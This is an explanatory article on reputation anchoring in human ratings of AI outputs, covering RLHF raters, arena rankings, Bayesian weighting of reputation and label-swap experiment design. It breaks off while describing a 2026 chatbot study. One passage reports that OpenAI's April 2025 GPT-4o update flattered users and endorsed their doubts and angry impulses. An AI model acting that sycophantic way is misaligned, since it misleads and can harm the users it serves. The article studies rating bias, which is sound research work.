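# Reputation anchoring in human ratings of AI outputs

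## Who rates AI outputs and what they know about the source

In human evaluation of AI, people called raters judge what AI models produce, such as a chatbot's answer, a piece of code or a research report. Developers use these judgments to train and rank models, mainly on work that no program can check. A program can't check whether a story is engaging, for example, because that is a matter of taste. Many raters have used ChatGPT or Claude for years, have read reviews, and hold some view of OpenAI or Google before they see the first output. Reputation anchoring is the effect of that earlier opinion on their ratings, beyond what the outputs justify.

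A rater's opinion of a source can affect a rating only if the rater has some idea where the output came from. A label such as a model's name, company logo or version number identifies the source. How much raters know and what happens to their ratings afterwards vary considerably between settings.

### Paid raters and reward models

Most paid rating is done for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response a person would prefer. The reward model then scores new responses as the first model is trained to make high-scoring responses more likely. Raters therefore influence the final model indirectly, and it can pick up any consistent bias in their choices.

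Some of OpenAI's projects include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document described in Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Google employs thousands of people through the contractor GlobalLogic to rate its Gemini chatbot and other products, and they often have ten minutes for each task, according to a Guardian article quoted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

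People who rate AI outputs often know whose product they are improving. Contractors on one OpenAI project read real ChatGPT conversations and criticise ChatGPT's replies, so they must know both the company and the product. About 1,000 software engineers have compared pairs of code samples to improve Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They did not know which model versions they were evaluating, according to Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026).

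According to published instructions, raters in other studies did not know which system wrote each response. The raters in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) knew that they were comparing three systems named "Baseline", "SFT-Only" and "SFT+DPO" (SFT and DPO are two kinds of further training), but they saw the responses labeled only A and B, in an order reshuffled for every question. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen raters compared long research reports after the researchers had removed model names, settings and any other data that could reveal the system.

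NVIDIA's project is the best documented of the large ones. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters, using responses from 17 models from several companies, including Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The guidelines say raters will see "two responses from different AI models" and tell them to skip any prompt about the assistant's own identity, which excludes many of the answers in which a model would name itself.

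Developers have long considered agreement when choosing raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, OpenAI screened applicants partly by whether they agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. Such screening makes raters more consistent, but it doesn't remove opinions they share with the researchers.

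### Two formats, and when a company's reputation cancels out

Raters either choose the better of two outputs (a pairwise comparison) or judge one output against a standard they hold in mind (an absolute rating). Many projects use both. For example, NVIDIA's raters scored each response from one to five on five qualities, then said which response they preferred and how strongly.

Whether raters compare outputs or give each an absolute rating matters a great deal for reputation anchoring, because RLHF raters often compare outputs from a single developer. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes the standard set-up as one in which both responses are random draws from the model being trained. Suppose that two outputs deserve ratings of $q_1$ and $q_2$, and that a rater who admires the company adds a bonus $c$ to anything it makes. The rater then compares $q_1 + c$ with $q_2 + c$, so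 the bonus cancels and the admiration doesn't change the choice. In an absolute rating, both outputs score too high by $c$.

Raters' beliefs about versions can bias a comparison even when both outputs come from the same company. Developers often compare an older version of a model with a newer one, or a model before some extra training with the same model after it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a comparison of the second kind, in which three people judged 150 anonymous pairs. If the raters in such a test knew which output came from the newer version, and expected newer to mean better, they would compare $q_1$ with $q_2 + v$, where $v$ is the bonus for newness. This would bias every comparison towards the conclusion the developer hopes for, that the new training worked. Hiding which version is newer prevents raters from knowing it directly,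 but they can still guess, and instructions that mention "Baseline" and "SFT+DPO" tell them that one of the models has had extra training.

Some ratings reflect hardly any opinion. One contractor who has trained models for several AI companies told Cox about either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. Such ratings add noise but don't by themselves favour any company. A hurried rater who can see a label, however, can judge by the name instead of spending ten minutes reading.

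### Arenas and the Bradley–Terry formula

An arena is a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the models. The best known arena began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. LMSYS's announcement post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. They chose pairwise votes because a crowd of strangers will not apply one grading scale consistently. Visitors who cannot choose may press "tie" or "both are bad", though "both are bad" is an absolute rating rather than a comparison.

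Arena visitors know a lot about AI companies, but if the site works as intended, they don't know which models wrote the two answers they are comparing. The site shows the names after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking. Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice in a separate mode, and Arena collects those votes for research.

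To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each model one strength score, $s$, and takes the chance that model A beats model B to depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap in scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Only gaps matter, so we can set B's score at 0 and A's at 0.41. If B also wins 60 of 100 votes against a third model, C, then C's score is about −0.41. The gap between A and C is then about 0.81, so the formula predicts that A would win about 69 of 100 votes against C, although nobody has compared them. An arena can therefore rank hundreds of models even when voters have rarely or never compared most pairs.

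The formula doesn't account for why people voted as they did. If A and B wrote equally good answers, but A got 60 of 100 votes instead of 50 because voters recognised and liked its maker, the formula would still put A's score 0.41 above B's. This error would also affect A's predicted record against C, which is based on the same score.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that reward models usually learn from the same formula, except that the scores belong to single responses instead of whole models. The developer adjusts the reward model until the responses raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The reward model receives the prompt and the response, but no source label. If raters had favoured one company's outputs because of the name, the reward model could fit their choices only through features of the text, so it would learn to reward that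 company's phrasing and layout even though raters were responding to the name.

Arena rankings also affect models' reputations. LMArena has written that its voters' preferences changed how developers train models and which models they release. The Guardian article on Google's raters cited the arena in reporting that Gemini 2.5 Pro was said to be better than OpenAI's o3. Someone who reads that and later rates a Gemini answer starts with an opinion formed by other raters.

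### Feedback buttons, reviewers and buyers

Inside a product, the users are the raters. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which collect absolute ratings, and it sometimes shows users two responses to the same question and asks which is better. These users know the company and the product, but they may not know that the model has changed. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name, and chose not to announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. When the name stays the same, users can easily carry over their opinion of the old model to the new one.

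For that update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals that reward a model in training, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. The company's early diagnosis was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It did not cite reputation as a cause, but the case shows that ratings from people who know whose product they are using can be used to train the next version.

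OpenAI also has in-house experts who spend time with each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks". They know that the model is their employer's latest candidate, which could make them lenient. In April 2025, some of them said that a new model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. These testers noticed a fault even though they knew the source, and their concern proved more accurate than the trial.

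Outside reviewers and buyers also usually know which model they are rating. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes using Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to work on his collection of software tools, with credits left over from his weekly allowance. Such a user has chosen the model and knows its maker, version number and price. Similarly, staff at a firm testing two assistants before buying one may have heard that one is the market leader, and their ratings decide the contract. Some of this prior knowledge may be useful to a buyer, because a model's record over a year provides information that twenty trial prompts cannot. Whether that knowledge should influence the rating depends on the rating's purpose.

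### Anchoring, the halo effect and a taste for length

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced anchoring in 1974, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial value and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

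Reputation anchoring differs from anchoring on the wheel's number because a model's reputation usually contains some information. The wheel's number was worthless as evidence, so any effect it had was a mistake, but a rater who gives some weight to a model's reputation may be acting sensibly. Raters err when they give it too much weight or keep relying on it after the outputs have contradicted it. Identifying that error requires a standard for how far their opinion should have moved.

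Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after he found that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than separate qualities plausibly could be. The officers' impression of one quality had influenced their marks for the others. Similarly, a rater can score a fluent AI answer high for accuracy without checking the facts. This requires no source label, because the impression comes from the answer itself. The halo effect overlaps with reputation anchoring when a rater admires a company and therefore marks its answer up on all five of NVIDIA's scales. Removing the label separates the two effects, because it should eliminate the influence of the company's reputation but not that of fluent prose.

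Raters' preferences for length and style can also look like reputation anchoring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that raters may favour a longer response because it seems more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong. If one company's models write long, confident answers, they will win votes even from people who have never heard of the company. A high win rate for a famous model is therefore weak evidence of reputation anchoring, even when raters could see the models' names.

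Raters' ordinary inconsistency also makes ratings harder to interpret. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to infer little from one person's change of mind or a disagreement between two people.

Whether a name changes the rating of the same output is a separate question from whether raters revise their opinion of a model too slowly. An experimenter can test the first by holding the output fixed and changing only the label. Testing the second requires a series of outputs, a record of the rater's opinion along the way, and a calculation of how much revision the outputs warranted. A rater might add half a point to every answer that bears OpenAI's name but stop after ten bad ones. The name would then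 have a large effect, but the rater would not be slow to revise. Another rater might revise too slowly even though the name has a small effect, adding only a tenth of a point but still doing so after a hundred bad answers.

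## Deciding whether a rating should include prior opinion

Before testing raters for reputation anchoring, an evaluator has to decide how much a model's reputation should influence a rating, since some influence can be appropriate.

### When reputation is evidence

When a firm choosing a model tries it on ten prompts, the results may be unusually good or bad by chance. The model's reputation, however, draws on thousands of other people's prompts.

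Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much weight to give each source of information. Let $q$ be the model's true quality, the average score its outputs would get over unlimited prompts. Before the trial, the buyer expects $q$ to be near $m$, the model's reputation, with variance $\tau^2$. A small $\tau$ means reputations are usually close to the truth. Each output's score equals $q$ plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$.

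If the buyer's uncertainty and the errors both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, Bayes' rule weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The reputation has precision $1/\tau^2$. The average score of $n$ outputs, $\bar{x}$, has variance $\sigma^2/n$ and therefore precision $n/\sigma^2$. The best estimate of quality is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{(n/\sigma^2)\,\bar{x} + (1/\tau^2)\,m}{n/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2}$$

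Multiplying the top and bottom by $\sigma^2\tau^2$ gives a simpler form, in which $w$ is the weight on the outputs:

$$\hat{q} = w\,\bar{x} + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll use the same precision-weighted average for judges who combine a shared prior with their own evidence.

Suppose that reputations are typically off by 10 points on a 100-point scale ($\tau = 10$) and that the scores of single outputs vary by 20 ($\sigma = 20$). After ten outputs, the weight on the evidence is 1,000/1,400, or 0.71, which leaves 0.29 for reputation. The weight on the evidence is 0.2 after one output and 0.96 after a hundred. It is 0.5 after four, so a reputation counts as much as four outputs.

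Using the reputation makes the buyer's estimate more accurate. Ten outputs alone give an average squared error of 40, and reputation alone gives 100. Combining them reduces the error to about 29.

Reputation can even justify choosing the model that scored lower in a trial. Say an incumbent with a reputation of 70 averages 60 over ten outputs, and a newcomer with a reputation of 50 averages 63 over its ten. The formula gives estimates of 62.9 for the incumbent and 59.3 for the newcomer, so the buyer should choose the incumbent, with about a 68% chance of picking the better model. If the averages stayed at 60 and 63, the newcomer would move ahead once the buyer had seen 27 outputs from each. People usually know less about a newcomer, so its $\tau$ should be larger. With ten outputs each, doubling the newcomer's $\tau$ to 20 raises its estimate to 61.8, still slightly below the incumbent's.

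All this assumes that reputations are right on average. Hype can inflate them, but in this example, combining the reputation with ten outputs is still better than ignoring it unless the inflation averages more than about 12 points. The reputation also has to be for the same model and similar work. If GPT-4o earned its reputation before an update, or on poetry when the buyer needs tax advice, $\tau$ should be larger, which gives the reputation less weight.

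### Why the same habit distorts pooled ratings

Now suppose that many raters each apply the formula and an evaluator averages their answers. Every rater puts 0.8 on the outputs and 0.2 on reputation, as the formula recommends after sixteen outputs. The incumbent has a true quality of 60 and a reputation of 70. The newcomer has a true quality of 63 and a reputation of 50. With enough raters to average out luck, the results are

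$$\text{incumbent: } 0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 70 = 62$$

$$\text{newcomer: } 0.8 \times 63 + 0.2 \times 50 = 60.4$$

The better model ranks lower, and adding raters doesn't correct this because they all start from the same two reputations. With these weights, a newcomer outranks an incumbent only if its lead in quality is more than a quarter of its deficit in reputation. The deficit here is 20 points, so a newcomer that is four points better would still rank lower.

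The error comes from averaging ratings that already contain the same prior, not from a mistake by any single rater. If a hundred raters each see sixteen different outputs, they see 1,600 in total, and the formula gives reputation a weight of 0.0025. Averaging their ratings gives it a weight of 0.2, which is 80 times too much. An evaluator who pooled the outputs first and added the reputation once would put the two models at almost exactly 60 and 63.

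The same problem arises in forecasting. Palley (2016) explains in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* that a simple average is the best way to combine forecasts based on independent and equally good information, but forecasters often rely on the same data. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) proved in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast* that averaging financial analysts' earnings forecasts gives too much weight to what they all know and too little to what each has found out. Rilling (2024) notes in *Neutral Pivoting* that this bias does not shrink as the crowd grows.

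Rilling also measured how much this matters, using data from twelve experiments in which groups of 46 to 165 people estimated quantities such as grocery prices, the calories in photographed food and a biased coin's chance of landing heads. They also guessed the average of the others' estimates, which offers a clue to how much of their information was shared. Rilling used these guesses to remove some of the shared information, and the result was more accurate than the simple average in all twelve experiments, significantly so in ten. In one coin experiment, the typical error fell from 12.8 to 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

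People also bring in opinions they held before the task. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, the researchers controlled which flips each participant saw, yet the average estimates leaned towards 50%. Palley and Soll suspect that some participants already believed that coins are fair. A rater who already believes that OpenAI's models are the best could shift a score in the same way, even if the instructions never mention reputation.

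The case against pooling opinions is weaker when everyone has the same evidence. If a hundred people rate the same ten outputs, averaging removes their individual errors, but those ten prompts may still happen to suit the model. The model's reputation can help correct for that. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) makes the general point that averages can work well when forecasters share most of their information.

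Even then, it is better to keep reputation out of the ratings and add it afterwards. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* points out that a forecast mixes shared and private information, so any weight on the forecast applies to both. Likewise, any weight on a rating that includes reputation applies to both the reputation and the rater's own judgment of the output. An evaluator can add reputation to ratings made without it using one line of arithmetic, but removing it from ratings that include it requires extra data and statistical assumptions.

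A defender of mixed ratings could reply that the error will correct itself over repeated rounds, but this happens quickly only if raters put a lot of weight on the outputs. If this month's scores become next month's reputations, the incumbent starts the second round at 62 and the newcomer at 60.4. With a weight of 0.8 on the outputs, the same raters then score them at 60.4 and 62.5, so the better model takes the lead after one extra round. With a weight of 0.3, the newcomer would need six rounds to overtake, and developers may have replaced both models by then.

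### When people revise too little and when too much

The raters in the examples so far have followed the formula. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether real people do, mostly with bags of coloured chips. An experimenter might describe two bags, one with 70% red chips and the other with 30%, then pick one at random and draw chips from it. The participant sees the chips and estimates the probability that they came from the mostly red bag.

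People in these experiments usually moved in the right direction but not far enough, which the psychologist Ward Edwards called conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards (2013, first published in 1968) estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. This puts the updating ratio, the revision a person made divided by the revision the evidence warranted, between 0.2 and 0.5. If 8 of 12 chips are red, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the mostly red bag at 97%, while a person with an updating ratio in Edwards's range, measured in log-odds, would say between 66% and 84%.

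Edwards concluded that the main cause was probably "misaggregation", meaning that people understood each chip on its own but combined the chips badly. A rater with this weakness could recognise every bad answer as bad and still think too well of the model after twenty of them.

The size of the shortfall varied with the task. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments in which people were less conservative when each observation was less informative. The starting probabilities made no difference. Participants learned more when they were paid for accuracy, and came closest to Bayes' rule when they gave odds on a logarithmic scale. The way an experimenter asks for an opinion can therefore change how slowly people appear to revise it.

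In a 2019 survey of this literature, which included 500 experimental treatments from 21 papers on two-bag experiments, the economist Daniel Benjamin called underreaction "by far the dominant direction of bias". But according to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024), those papers used mostly strong evidence. Whenever participants saw a single observation, it was at least 60% likely to point to the right answer.

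Augenblick and colleagues extended the test to much weaker evidence. They told 500 people about a green and a purple deck of cards with different shares of diamonds and spades. A computer chose a deck at random and showed one card from it, and the participant estimated the chance that the card came from each deck. Each person played twelve rounds. In the main version, the probability that the card pointed to the right deck ranged from barely above 50% to about 95%. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, so the exact answer was hard to work out mentally.

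Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative. They overreacted to cards that were right less than 64% of the time and underreacted to more accurate ones. The researchers fitted a curve in which perceived strength is $0.88\,S^{0.76}$, where $S$ is the true strength in log-odds. On that curve, a card that warrants 55% confidence produces about 56%, and one that warrants 90% produces about 83%.

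They attribute this pattern to people's uncertainty about how strong a piece of evidence is. Most people can tell which answer a card favors, but they have only a rough idea of how much it should change their estimate, so they make a moderate change. That is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. The pattern was stronger among people who did worse on a short reasoning test, and in earlier rounds, when participants had less practice. Of those who saw a card that carried no information, 96% correctly said 50%, so participants weren't answering at random.

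The result also held outside the card game. A second group of 500 people showed the same pattern when the two possibilities did not start out equally likely. Another 500, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chance of winning as a hypothetical game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the final result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, which are much stronger evidence.

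Both findings could apply to a rater who works through a series of outputs. Suppose that model A wins either 60% or 40% of comparisons with model B, and the rater considers these equally likely. One win for A should raise the rater's confidence in the 60% figure from 50% to 60%, and seven wins in ten should raise it to 84%. The card experiments suggest that the rater would adjust slightly too much after the first comparison and too little after ten. The shortfall after ten could be even larger, because Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react less to several observations than to a single one of the same total strength. However, judging cards is very different from rating AI outputs, and these participants had no favourite deck to defend.

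How much raters revise their opinions also depends on the question they answer. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) gave people the same information and asked for two kinds of judgment. Participants underreacted when they inferred the hidden state that had produced the information, but overreacted when they forecast what would come next. An evaluator might therefore find that raters are slower to change their answer to "How good is this model?" than their answer to "How good will its next output be?"

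The theoretical model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts that people overreact to noisy evidence in complex environments. Judging a chatbot on a few varied prompts fits that description well. Evaluators should therefore not assume that raters are slow to change their opinions, even though most older experiments found that people are.

### Slow compared with what

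In the laboratory, an experimenter can call a revision too small because the share of red chips determines the right answer. There is no comparable known quantity for a model's reputation. A rater might give a model 70 before a trial, see ten outputs that average 60, and then give it 64. Whether that revision is too small depends on how reliable the reputation was. With $\sigma = 20$, the formula gives the following results.

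| Typical error of reputations ($\tau$) | Warranted revision | Rater's revision | Updating ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3.8 points | 6 points | 1.56 (overreaction) |
| 10 points | 7.1 points | 6 points | 0.84 (underreaction) |
| 20 points | 9.1 points | 6 points | 0.66 (underreaction) |

The same behaviour counts as overreaction if reputations are usually within 5 points of the truth, and as underreaction if they are usually off by 10 or more. Anyone who says raters revise too slowly should therefore state the values of $\tau$ and $\sigma$ they assume. An evaluator can estimate $\sigma$ from the spread of scores across one model's outputs, and $\tau$ by comparing earlier models' reputations with their later results in large blind tests.

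Researchers also have to record the rater's starting opinion. Augenblick and colleagues explain that a mistaken starting belief is easy to allow for if the researcher has observed it, and much harder if not. For example, a rater who ends at 64 may have started at 80 and moved a long way, or started at 65 and hardly moved.

Raters may also know things that the evaluator doesn't. Augenblick and colleagues faced this problem when they studied betting on about 260,000 sporting events, because bettors may know about an injury that is missing from the researchers' data. They used a benchmark that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If people follow Bayes' rule, their beliefs should on average move only as much as their uncertainty falls. More movement suggests overreaction, and less suggests underreaction. Betting prices moved too much early in games and too little near the end, and prices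 of S&P 500 options broadly followed the same pattern as expiry approached. The method needs many series of beliefs, so it suits an arena better than a panel of six raters.

### A rule for each use

Ratings used to train a model should not reflect reputation. The strongest argument for including it is that raters can't always check an answer. Someone who can't verify a claim about drug doses has good reason to trust it more if it comes from a model that is usually right about medicine. But a reward model works from the text alone, so it could learn to reward unverified claims written in the trusted model's style. The evaluator should hide the source, give raters the time and tools to check facts, and let them say when they can't tell whether an answer is correct.

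A ranking should also leave reputation out, because it pools ratings from many people who share the same opinions. The same applies to pairwise votes between models from different companies. Readers can add what they know about a company themselves, but they will count its reputation twice if the scores already include it.

A buyer choosing a model to deploy should factor in reputation once, after the trial. Before seeing any outputs, the buyer writes down each model's expected score and how far off that expectation could be. Staff then rate the outputs without knowing the source, and the buyer averages their ratings and applies the formula. The calculation is done on paper because people often weigh evidence badly in their heads. If three staff members each included reputation in their own scores, the average would give it too much weight, because each person would have weighed it against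 only their own evidence, while the buyer has evidence from all three. Some of what a buyer knows about a company, such as how often its service fails or how long it supports old versions, has nothing to do with output quality and should be considered separately in the purchasing decision.

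## Testing whether a name changes the rating of the same output

In a label swap, an experimenter shows people the same output under different names to find out whether the name affects their ratings. Suppose an answer averages 72 points among raters who think Google's model wrote it, and 66 among raters who think an unknown company's model did. If chance decided who saw which name, and enough people took part to make luck an unlikely explanation, then the name caused the 6-point difference, which is called the label effect. The experimenter can measure this effect without knowing what score the answer deserved.

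### Setting up the experiment

The experimenter first collects and stores the outputs, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Every rater should see the same text in the same layout, whatever the label. According to *Does it matter which search engine is used?* (2017), people used to one search engine's interface may judge other engines worse because their interfaces are unfamiliar. The same could happen if raters saw one answer in a copy of ChatGPT's window and another in a copy of Gemini's. The experimenter should also discard any output in which a model names itself or its maker, because the name would contradict a false label.

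Next, a computer randomly gives each output its true label, a false label or no label. The unlabeled ratings provide a baseline for measuring each label's effect. If the answer above averages 70 without a label, Google's name raised its rating by 2 points and the unknown company's name lowered it by 4.

When a label is false, the text may not fit the name. Someone who uses Claude every day might mark down an answer labeled "Claude" because it doesn't read like Claude's work. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) describes an experiment that controlled for this kind of mismatch, though it tested automated search engines instead of people. The researchers swapped the brand names on web pages and separately measured how far a page fell in the rankings because its text described another brand's product.

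With human raters, the experimenter can take outputs from two companies and show all of them under both names. These invented averages show how to separate the name from the fit:

| | Labeled "Company A" | Labeled "Company B" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by A's model | 74 | 68 |
| Written by B's model | 70 | 68 |

A's name adds 6 points to the ratings of A's own outputs but only 2 to B's. The label effect is the average of the two, 4 points. Half the difference between them, 2 points, is the gain from a label that fits the text. An experimenter who tested only A's outputs would have estimated the label effect at 6 points.

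No rater should see the same output twice. People who read one answer under two names will probably recognise it, guess the purpose of the experiment and repeat their first score. The usual solution is to divide both the raters and the outputs into groups and rotate the labels:

| Raters | Outputs 1–10 | Outputs 11–20 | Outputs 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | True label | False label | No label |
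| Group 2 | False label | No label | True label |
| Group 3 | No label | True label | False label |

Each rater reads each output only once but sees all three kinds of label. Across raters, each output appears under all three, so if outputs 1–10 happen to be the best, they raise the average for each label equally.

A name can't affect people who don't notice it, so the experimenter should ask raters at the end whose model they think wrote the outputs. Asking before they rate anything would draw more attention to the label than it gets in ordinary work. Some raters may have noticed the name but not believed it, so the experimenter should ask separately whether they believed it.

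The main analysis should include everyone assigned to see a label, even those who fail this check, because excluding them can undo the random assignment. If people remember "OpenAI" more easily than an invented name, those who pass the check in the invented-name group will be unusually attentive, and attentive people may give different scores. A second analysis can look at those who noticed the label.

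False labels also deceive the raters. A university experiment that uses them normally needs ethical approval and an explanation to participants afterwards. A company that deceives its regular raters may find that they distrust its labels from then on. Comparing true labels with no labels avoids the deception and still gives the company most of the information it needs. For example, it might find that Google's outputs gain 3 points when labelled and a smaller developer's gain none.

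### How many raters it takes

The number of raters needed depends on the smallest label effect worth detecting. Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations, here the standard deviation of different raters' scores for the same output. If that is 20 points, an effect of 0.2 is 4 points, which would be enough to cancel the better newcomer's 3-point lead over the incumbent in the earlier example.

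For two groups of raters who each give one rating, the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of a false alarm when the name has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really is of size $d$.

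| Label effect ($d$) | Raters per group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 392 |
| 0.28 | 200 |
| 0.43 | 85 |
| 0.54 | 54 |
| 0.66 | 36 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of raters needed. The experiment also needs more raters if some don't notice the name. If only 60% notice it, an effect of 0.2 among them shrinks to 0.12 across the whole group, and the experiment needs about 1,090 people per group.

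Rotating the labels can greatly reduce the number of raters needed, because when the same person rates outputs under both names, that person's general generosity or strictness cancels out. Suppose these differences between people account for 30% of the variation in scores, and each rater scores ten outputs under each of two names. If the name affects everyone equally, detecting an effect of 0.2 then takes about 28 raters in total instead of 784. If its effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, the total rises to about 46. However, raters who see the names change are more likely to guess the experiment's purpose and adjust their scores.

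Label swaps also work with pairwise comparisons. All raters compare the same two outputs, but half see the names swapped. Suppose one output wins 55% of votes when it has the more famous name and 45% when the other output has it. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the name's effect is half the difference between the two log-odds, or about 0.20. Detecting an effect of this size takes roughly 389 votes under each arrangement, each from a different person.

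If an experiment finds no significant difference, the name may still have an effect too small for the experiment to detect. To conclude that any effect is negligible, the experimenter needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect above a chosen size. If the true effect is zero, the test needs about 428 raters per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out effects of 0.2 or more in either direction.

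### Identical search results under four brands

Researchers tried swapping labels on search results long before they had chatbots to test. *Brand Awareness and the Evaluation of Search Results* (Jansen, Zhang and Zhang, 2007) describes an experiment with 32 people aged 18 to 25 at an American university. The researchers sent four queries to Google, including one about camping in Mexico and one about manufactured homes, and removed everything that identified Google from the results. They then showed the same results under the name of Google, Yahoo!, MSN Live Search or AI2RS, an engine they had built. Each participant worked through all four queries, and the researchers varied the order of both the queries and the engines.

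Jansen and colleagues measured precision, the share of results that participants judged relevant. Average precision was 0.42 for Yahoo!, 0.36 for Google, 0.34 for MSN and 0.32 for AI2RS, although the results were identical. The gap between Yahoo! and AI2RS, which they reported as a 25% difference, is about a quarter of the overall average of 0.36.

This finding is much weaker than the headline figure suggests. The paper gives no significance test, and with 32 people spread over sixteen combinations of query and brand, each average rests on about eight people. Google's scores also varied widely by query. It came last of the four brands on three queries, with scores of 0.25 to 0.27, and first on manufactured homes, with 0.69. Without the manufactured homes query, Google would have finished last overall, behind an unknown engine. That pattern would be surprising if the best-known name had a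 consistent advantage.

A longer article by Jansen, Zhang and Schultz (2009), which also describes 32 participants and the same four engines, concluded that brand played a role but that its effect varied between subjects. Two other papers are also relevant to the search-engine evidence. *Does brandname influence perceived search result quality?*, by Bailey, Thomas and Hawking, looked at Yahoo!, Google and a third name, WebKumara. *Googling Bing*, by Ataullah and Lank (2010), returned to the question for Google and Bing.

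Even a modest brand effect could matter when products are close in quality. In *Does it matter which search engine is used?*, people judged Google's results more relevant than Bing's, but the differences were small and, on most measures, not statistically significant. If brands shifted relevance judgments by around 25%, a comparison with the names showing would have been a poor measure of the results' quality.

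### Placebo effects of AI descriptions

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient that can still make patients feel better because they expect it to. In *The placebo effect of artificial intelligence in human–computer interaction* (2023), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues looked for a similar effect in people's use of AI. They gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an AI system was adapting the task to help them, though no such system existed. People who believed in the system expected to do better, and their higher expectations persisted after they finished the puzzles.

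Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told some people that a chatbot had caring motives and others that it was manipulative or had no motives. Those who believed it was caring found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that people's trust in a machine learning model's predictions depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed.

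These experiments showed that a description can affect opinions of an AI system even after people have used it. They didn't test reputation anchoring directly, because their descriptions concerned a system's motives, its accuracy or whether it existed, and no participant scored a fixed set of outputs from a company they already knew. A 2026 experiment came closer by using the names of real models.

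### Chatbots described as better or worse than they were

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people in the United States to one of six chatbots and told most of them that they were using a different one. The chatbots were three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three Anthropic models (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Before starting, participants saw a web page introducing a weak, middling or strong model from the company that made their assigned chatbot. The page gave the model's name, its release year and scores from one to four for reasoning, speed and creativity. The researchers based the reasoning and creativity scores on the models' LMArena rankings.

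Every real model appeared with every description from its family, which made eighteen combinations with nine people in each. An accurate description went to 54 participants. Another 54 were "Oversold", so someone using GPT-3.5 might read about GPT-5, and the other 54 were "Undersold".

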